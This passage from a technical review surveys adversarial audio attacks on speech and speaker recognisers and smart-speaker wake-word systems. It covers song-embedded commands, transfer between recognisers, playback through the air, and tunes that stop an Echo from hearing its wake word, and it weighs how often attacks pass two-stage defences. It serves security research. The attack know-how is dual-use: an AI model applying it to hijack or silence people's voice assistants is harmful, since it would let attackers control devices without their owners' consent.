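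Kenansville, KENKU and SMACK all did well against the temporal dependency check on partial transcripts, although none was optimised against it. Abdullah and colleagues tested the check on 266 altered recordings and 534 genuine ones, using Google's recogniser. The area under the ROC curve was 0.527, whereas the check's designers had reported 0.936 for older attacks. Abdullah and colleagues left out the one-fifth of altered recordings that produced no transcript. These would have passed the check because two empty transcripts match perfectly, though a service could easily reject an empty transcript.

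The area was 0.534 for SMACK, compared with 0.92 for noise-based attacks that used the same original recordings and target phrases. The likely reason in both cases is that these attacks change the speech in much the same way throughout, so the first half, transcribed alone, tends to contain the same errors as in the full recording.

Wu and colleagues report the share of attacks that still succeeded with each defence in place, which is more useful when a recording must pass two checks. They ran ten commands against five commercial services and compared KENKU's song version with Devil's Whisper, which trains a substitute model for each service, and NI-Occam, which was designed for playback through the air.

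| Defence | KENKU | Devil's Whisper | NI-Occam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 70% | 24% |
| MP3 compression | 96% | 46% | 18% |
| Temporal dependency | 88% | 42% | 16% |
| Agreement between recognisers | 100% | 30% | 20% |
| WaveGuard | 64% | 16% | 4% |

All of these defences add a second condition that an attack must meet, except MP3 compression, which changes the audio without classifying it. WaveGuard stopped 36 per cent of the KENKU attacks and more than three quarters of the successful Devil's Whisper attacks.

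An attacker who knew about WaveGuard could still submit the recordings that already worked, so KENKU's 64 per cent is a lower limit on what an adaptive attacker could achieve at that detector setting. Wu and colleagues point out that such an attacker could also apply WaveGuard's transformation inside the first loss, but they give no results for this version. These tests also do not show how much louder a perturbation must be to beat a defence, because the attacks were not optimised again for each defence.

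Yu and colleagues also ran 120 SMACK recordings, made to fool speaker systems, through a detector of fake speech. It classified 113 of them (94 per cent) as genuine. They do not state how many of the 120 also fooled the speaker system, but the attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time in the main experiment. If that rate held here, between 93 and 94 per cent of the recordings would have fooled both systems.

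This result would be stronger with a control. SMACK rebuilds speech with a neural network, and a fake-speech detector should detect that sort of processing. If the detector also accepted speech from the same generator with its rhythm and intonation unchanged, the result would indicate a gap in the detector's training rather than an advantage of the attack. Either way, an attacker who used this generator would have got past this detector without extra effort.

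### Transfer between recognisers

Targeted transfer was rare in early work. Wu and colleagues made song-based recordings with the 2018 attack, which worked every time on DeepSpeech, and sent them to the five commercial services. None of the ten commands worked on any service. A perturbation only just strong enough to fool one model has no margin for differences in another, and a targeted attack needs the whole phrase to transfer, while an untargeted attack needs only one error to do so. If each character of a 20-character phrase had a 90 per cent chance of transferring, independently of the others, the whole phrase would transfer only 12 per cent of the time.

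KENKU's recordings transfer because they imitate the sound of the spoken command rather than the quirks of one model. To test agreement between recognisers, Wu and colleagues counted a recording as successful if at least four of the five services, including the target, returned the command. They found such a recording for every command and every target. This result is directly relevant to defences that use a second recogniser as a check. A system that requires all of its recognisers to agree would be stricter than this test, which allowed one to disagree.

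The attack needs a louder perturbation, with an average SNR of 12 dB, or about one sixteenth of the song's power. In a listening test, 44 per cent of responses called the altered songs normal, compared with 83 per cent for unaltered songs. Only 3 per cent identified the command within two plays. In KENKU's other version, where the command sounds like noise, 70 per cent of listeners understood it within two plays.

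For untargeted attacks, Abdullah and colleagues estimated that recordings made to fool a resistant model usually transfer to a less resistant one. The estimated rate was 42 to 87 per cent from Google's telephone model to four other recognisers, but only 3 per cent from DeepSpeech to the telephone model. They calculated these rates by assuming that an attack would transfer if it distorted the audio at least as much as the average attack on the second model did, and did not check them by submitting the recordings. If the estimates are right, an attacker should develop the recording against the most resistant model available.

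More recent attacks transfer to other models without any queries, mostly when the attacker will accept any wrong transcript. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents AudioShield, a tool meant to protect callers from automated surveillance. It encodes speech with an autoencoder (a network that compresses a signal and reconstructs it), adds one fixed perturbation to the compressed form, and decodes the result. Training also moves the compressed speech closer to that of a chosen phrase, which improves transfer even though the phrase need not appear in the transcript. AudioShield garbled the transcript more than 75 per cent of the time on four commercial services and on two recognisers built on large language models. DUAP's rate of 60 to 84 per cent on commercial recognisers also measured garbled transcripts.

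Jin and colleagues also describe ZQ-Attack, which optimises a perturbation against several different types of recogniser at once. This reduces the risk of overfitting the perturbation to one model, but takes much more computation.

TransferBreaker (Nafez and colleagues, October 2026) concerns more closely related models, a public recogniser and an organisation's private, fine-tuned version of it. The untargeted attack still transferred after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech. It makes no queries, so hiding the system's answers would not hinder it.

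Their defence trains the private model on recordings that fool the public one. Ordinary training on attacked examples tries to make the model less sensitive to every perturbation, whereas this method concentrates on those an attacker with the public model would find. The training also includes perturbations based on both models' gradients, and keeps the private model's internal representation of an attacked recording close to the public model's representation of the clean one. The defence reduced the average word error rate under attack from 92.6 to 27.8 per cent. An attacker who imitates the training does considerably better than this average suggests, as the earlier Polish results showed.

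TransferBreaker did not include a second check, but it suggests a risk for an operator who fine-tunes both a public recogniser and a public detector, because an attacker could optimise one perturbation against the two public versions. Nobody appears to have tested this. The closest direct measurement is Kassis and Hengartner's experiment with substitute models, but their two targets were a speaker model and a countermeasure.

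### Playback through the air

A loudspeaker, a room and a microphone all alter the recording before either check receives it. Wu and colleagues played their recordings from a laptop to the Apple, Google and Amazon assistants on a phone. The song version had succeeded every time when sent directly to the cloud services. Played aloud to the assistants, it succeeded 60 per cent of the time at 10 centimetres, 50 per cent at 30 centimetres and 17 per cent at one metre. The assistants are different systems from the cloud services, so playing the recording aloud is not the only possible cause of the drop.

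They counted a recording as successful if it worked at least once in three plays. If the plays were independent, the chance per play would be about 26 per cent at 10 centimetres and 6 per cent at one metre. The chance per play is the relevant figure for a system that locks after a failed attempt. They also activated each assistant with a button, because its wake-word detector usually checks the owner's voice as well. The playback test therefore skipped the acoustic check that an attacker would normally have to pass first.

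Yu and colleagues played SMACK recordings to four phones and tested what the phones picked up on speech-recognition and speaker-recognition systems. The attack succeeded 57 per cent of the time at 50 centimetres and 30 per cent at two metres. Two older attacks that add noise succeeded only 5 and 13 per cent of the time at two metres. Optimising SMACK with a simulation of the room raised its success rate to 65 per cent at 50 centimetres but did not change it at two metres.

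Part of this loss would occur without the attack. With the loudspeaker two metres away, the recognisers transcribed only 57 per cent of ordinary speech clips correctly, and the speaker systems identified 64 per cent. SMACK's success rate at that distance was about half the rate for unaltered speech. Untargeted attacks should lose less, since further distortion can only make a correct transcript less likely. AudioShield still succeeded 69 per cent of the time over the air.

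With a two-stage defence, playback could hurt the attacker both by weakening the perturbation and by adding loudspeaker traces, which countermeasures against replayed speech are designed to detect. An attack that still works after playback may fail such a check, even if the detector would have accepted the same file sent directly. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues included a replay detector in their playback tests.

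## Wake-word systems in use

In their playback tests, Wu and colleagues activated each assistant with a button. In normal use, a phrase such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri" activates a smart speaker, and in most products two models have to recognise the phrase. A small acoustic detector on the device runs all the time. When it registers a match, a larger model on the device or a recogniser on the maker's server checks the same audio. This is probably the most common two-stage defence in use, although it is meant to save power and avoid accidental activations, not to stop attackers.

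### How the makers divide the work

*A Cascade Architecture for Keyword Spotting on Mobile Devices* (Gruenstein, Alvarez et al., 2017) describes Google's design for phones. The first detector takes up 13 kilobytes and runs on a low-power chip that stores the last two seconds of sound. The detector estimates how probable each sound in the keyword is and computes a score between 0 and 1, which is high only if those sounds occur in the right order. If the score is high enough, the chip passes the stored audio to a larger detector on the main processor, which draws 10 to 100 times as much current. The server can then run a third check as part of full speech recognition.

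The table shows how the two detectors on the phone perform together. The false-alarm figures come from 924 hours of background television, and the rejection figures from 65,581 recordings of people saying the keyword.

| First detector: false alarms per hour | Both: false alarms per hour | First detector: keywords rejected | Both: keywords rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 0.03 | – | 3.1% |
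| 0.5 | 0.006 | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.006 | 3.4% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.02 | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 0.02 | 1.2% | 3.5% |

The two detectors make many of the same mistakes. About two-thirds of the second detector's false alarms (0.02 of 0.03 per hour) occurred during false alarms from the first. If the errors were unrelated, almost none would have, because the first detector's ten false alarms an hour, each lasting about two seconds, cover only roughly 0.6 per cent of the audio. The counts are small, about 18 alarms out of 28, and some overlap is inevitable because both detectors respond mainly to speech.

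Gruenstein and colleagues trained both detectors on the same data so that the second would reject few genuine keywords that the first had accepted. This is convenient for users but may also help an attacker, since models trained on the same data are more likely to share weaknesses. Adding a speaker check after the detectors reduces false alarms by a further factor of 5 to 10 and raises the rejection rate for the owner's keywords by less than one percentage point.

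Apple's *Voice trigger detection from LVCSR hypothesis lattices* (2020) puts the second check on the server. The server has to transcribe every request anyway, so the method uses the alternative transcripts that the recogniser considered to compute the probability that the user said "Hey Siri". Apple has also worked on a filter that judges whether speech is addressed to the assistant. In *Knowledge Transfer for Efficient On-device False Trigger Mitigation*, Dighe, Marchi and colleagues (2020) report that their version removes 87 per cent of false triggers while keeping 99 per cent of genuine requests. It runs on the device and uses only audio, because transcribing a conversation recorded by accident would itself be a privacy problem.

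The most detailed account of Amazon's system comes from outside the company, in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* by Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), who gained full access to the software of a first-generation Echo. Its detector accepted a wake word at a score above 0.57, or above 0.43 if the Echo was playing music or in a call. The Echo then began streaming audio to Amazon, where a more powerful recogniser checked for the wake word again. If it found none, the server sent the Echo a command to stop streaming, usually within one or two seconds of the first detection. Amazon introduced this server check in May 2017, and Schönherr and colleagues found that Apple, Google and Microsoft used one too.

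A second stage can make a system more lenient. In Apple's *Progressive Voice Trigger Detection* (2020), the device accepts a phrase at once if an early score is high enough, and otherwise waits for a later, more accurate score. Compared with using the early score alone, this cut false rejections by 66 per cent and added 17 per cent to the average delay. Xiaomi's speaker also seemed to upload near misses so that the server could accept phrases the device had rejected. An attacker needs a high score from only one of the two stages to wake such a system.

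These designs date from 2017 to 2020, and the thresholds in particular may have changed. Researchers are still working on false activation. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) proposes another layer that catches false wake-ups after transcription, and cites a 2026 US patent with the same aim.

### Sounds that wake a speaker by accident

Schönherr and colleagues also measured how often ordinary speech gets past these checks. They put 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker, and played them television shows, news and recorded speech. Light sensors on the smart speakers' indicator lights registered each activation. The team replayed every suspected trigger ten times and discarded those that contained the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander".

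In 288 hours of English audio, researchers found 99 accidental triggers for "Alexa", 77 for "Computer", 57 for "Amazon" and 43 for "Echo". Google's speaker had 16, Apple's 8 and Microsoft's Cortana 197. Most triggers were phrases that sound like the wake word, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa", "OK, cool" for "OK Google" and "a city" for "Hey Siri". When each trigger was replayed ten times, about three quarters of those for the Amazon and Google speakers worked at least four times.

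About half of the triggers also passed the server's check, though the share varied by wake word and was much lower for Cortana, at 8 out of 197. Schönherr and colleagues inferred these shares mainly from the indicator lights. They counted a trigger as having passed if the light stayed on for more than two seconds, so a slow rejection could have counted as a pass. The server's decision also sometimes changed when they replayed the same sound.

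Even with that uncertainty, half is far too large a share for the errors to be unrelated, since a server that accepted half of all ordinary speech as a wake word would be useless. The simplest explanation is that "a lesson" sounds like "Alexa", so any model that tolerates different accents and noisy rooms is likely to confuse them. A quiet perturbation relies instead on features that people barely notice, and the study doesn't show whether the device and the server share weaknesses of that kind.

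It also does not show how well a joint attack would work, because nobody optimised the sounds against either stage. An attacker would play many candidates and keep those that passed both checks, rather than pick triggers at random. Eight sounds already passed both checks for Cortana.

Several studies searched for triggers deliberately. Schönherr and colleagues had a speech synthesiser read 50,000 English words in ten voices, and found 826 triggers. They then tried to predict which words would work from a weighted count of the differences in pronunciation:

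$$\frac{s\,S+d\,D+i\,I}{N}$$

The distance measure is the word error rate formula applied to individual speech sounds, with separate weights for substitutions, deletions and insertions. The best weights were 1.46, 1.30 and 0.24, so an extra sound mattered much less than a missing one. When the measure also included which sounds differed, 32 of the 100 words closest to "Computer" woke the speaker, compared with 17 when all differences counted equally. In *LeakyPick* (2020), an Echo Dot reliably reacted to 89 words other than its wake word, and more than half had phonetic spellings at least three edits away from that of "Alexa".

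*FakeWake* (2021) automated the search and produced 965 such words for eight speakers. The search favored words that woke the speaker often and sounded unlike the real wake word, but it did not select for passing the server's check. The study also detected activations from the indicator light, so it does not report what share passed the second stage.

A stronger search for fake wake words does not necessarily find ones that are harder for people to recognise. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) used a genetic algorithm to find fake wake words. The most effective ones woke Alexa, Google's assistant and Siri every time, and Samsung's Bixby 70 per cent of the time. But they sounded so much like the real wake words that a human listener might also confuse the two, so an attacker gains little by using them instead of the real ones.

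### A wake word and a command in one recording

An attack works only if the assistant wakes and then transcribes a command. *Devil's Whisper* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes the clearest published case of one altered recording causing both on real products. The team hid phrases such as "Okay Google, navigate to my home" in music and played them to Google Assistant, Google Home, Amazon Echo and Microsoft Cortana.

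The attackers had no access to the products' models. For each maker's online transcription service, they trained a substitute model with about 1,500 queries and combined it with an unrelated open-source recogniser. Both local models were speech recognisers, so the attack also had to transfer to the wake-word detector. For 98 per cent of the target commands, at least one recording worked on the devices. No participant in a listening study could identify a command after hearing a recording once.

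However, a recording counted as successful if the device carried out the command at least twice in up to 30 plays, so the chance per play could be as low as about 7 per cent. That might be enough for an attacker whose song plays repeatedly near the device. The 98 per cent figure also combines the effects of the two checks and of playback through the air, and doesn't show how often the assistant woke but misrecognised the command. The result shows that a joint attack on these products was possible in 2020, but not how much harder it is to pass both checks than one.

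Chen, Yuan and colleagues had contacted the vendors and were waiting for replies when they published. Microsoft has since discontinued Cortana. The method still fooled commercial transcription services most of the time in Wu and colleagues' 2023 comparison, though that test had no wake-word stage. Neither result shows how often the method would succeed against the assistants on sale in 2026.

Some products also have a defence against mass playback. Amazon compares incoming audio with fingerprints of known recordings so that its own advertisements don't wake people's speakers. If the same sound wakes many devices at once, as when someone says "Alexa" on live television, Amazon's servers signal the devices to stop. This second check might limit an attack broadcast by radio, but a recording played in one room would not wake enough devices to trigger it.

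### Keeping the assistant silent

An attacker who wants the assistant to ignore its owner has an easier task. If the detector on the device misses the wake word, the device sends nothing to the server, and the second check never runs.

Li, Qu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Music*, attacked the Echo in this way with a guitar-like tune. They chose the wake-word detector partly because Amazon retrained its server recogniser often, while it updated the model on the device much less frequently. They built their own version of the detector from Amazon's published designs and adjusted the pitch and volume of each note, θ, to maximise

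$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathcal{L}_{\text{wake}}(f(t(x+\delta_\theta)),\,y)-\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hear}}(x,\delta_\theta)\bigr]$$

Here *x* is a recording that may contain the wake word, *y* is the correct answer, δ_θ is the tune and *f* is the copied detector. The function *t* simulates the echoes of a room, and the average is over many rooms and recordings. The second term penalises sound that the speech would not mask, as in Qin and colleagues' attack. This attack also has two goals, but only one concerns a check in the product.

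Li and colleagues report the *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of activations that were correct) and recall (the share of wake words detected). When they played the tune aloud, the score fell from 93.4 to 11.0 per cent on the copied detector and from 92.5 to 11.0 per cent on a real Echo.

The Echo's recall under attack is probably a more reliable figure than its precision. The reported precision of 11 per cent implies about eight false activations for every correct one, yet Li and colleagues describe false activations as relatively uncommon. Recall fell from 92 to 10 per cent, which directly measures how well the attacker stopped the device from detecting its wake word.

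They then varied the volume of the tune and the positions of the loudspeaker and the person speaking. The spoken wake word averaged 70 decibels. The next table combines the results for the 27 arrangements they tried at each volume, with ten attempts per arrangement.

| Volume of the tune | Times the Echo responded |
|---|---|
| 70 dB | 20 of 270 (7%) |
| 60 dB | 27 of 270 (10%) |
| 50 dB | 62 of 270 (23%) |
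| 40 dB | 107 of 270 (40%) |

Even at 40 decibels, far quieter than the voice of the person speaking, the attack tune made the Echo miss most of the wake words. The Echo responded 89 times out of 90 when ordinary guitar music played at 70 decibels, but only 14 times out of 90 when the attack tune played at the same volume and distance. The tune's optimisation therefore mattered much more than the noise it added.

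The Echo never responded when the tune started a second before the wake word, and always responded when it started a second after. An attacker who cannot predict when someone will speak has to play the tune continuously, and the Echo then responded to 4 of 90 attempts in these tests. The tune stopped working when Li and colleagues left the simulated rooms out of the optimisation.

An attacker could also let the speaker wake and then garble the command, as untargeted attacks on recognisers do. A design that accepts a high score from either stage resists suppression better, because the attacker has to lower both scores, but is also easier to wake.

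An operator can make the same tradeoff by changing the threshold. The Echo lowers its threshold from 0.57 to 0.43 during music, which presumably helps it hear its owner over its own sound. A tune designed to keep the Echo from waking would then have to push the score lower, but a phrase like "a lesson" could wake it with less resemblance to "Alexa".
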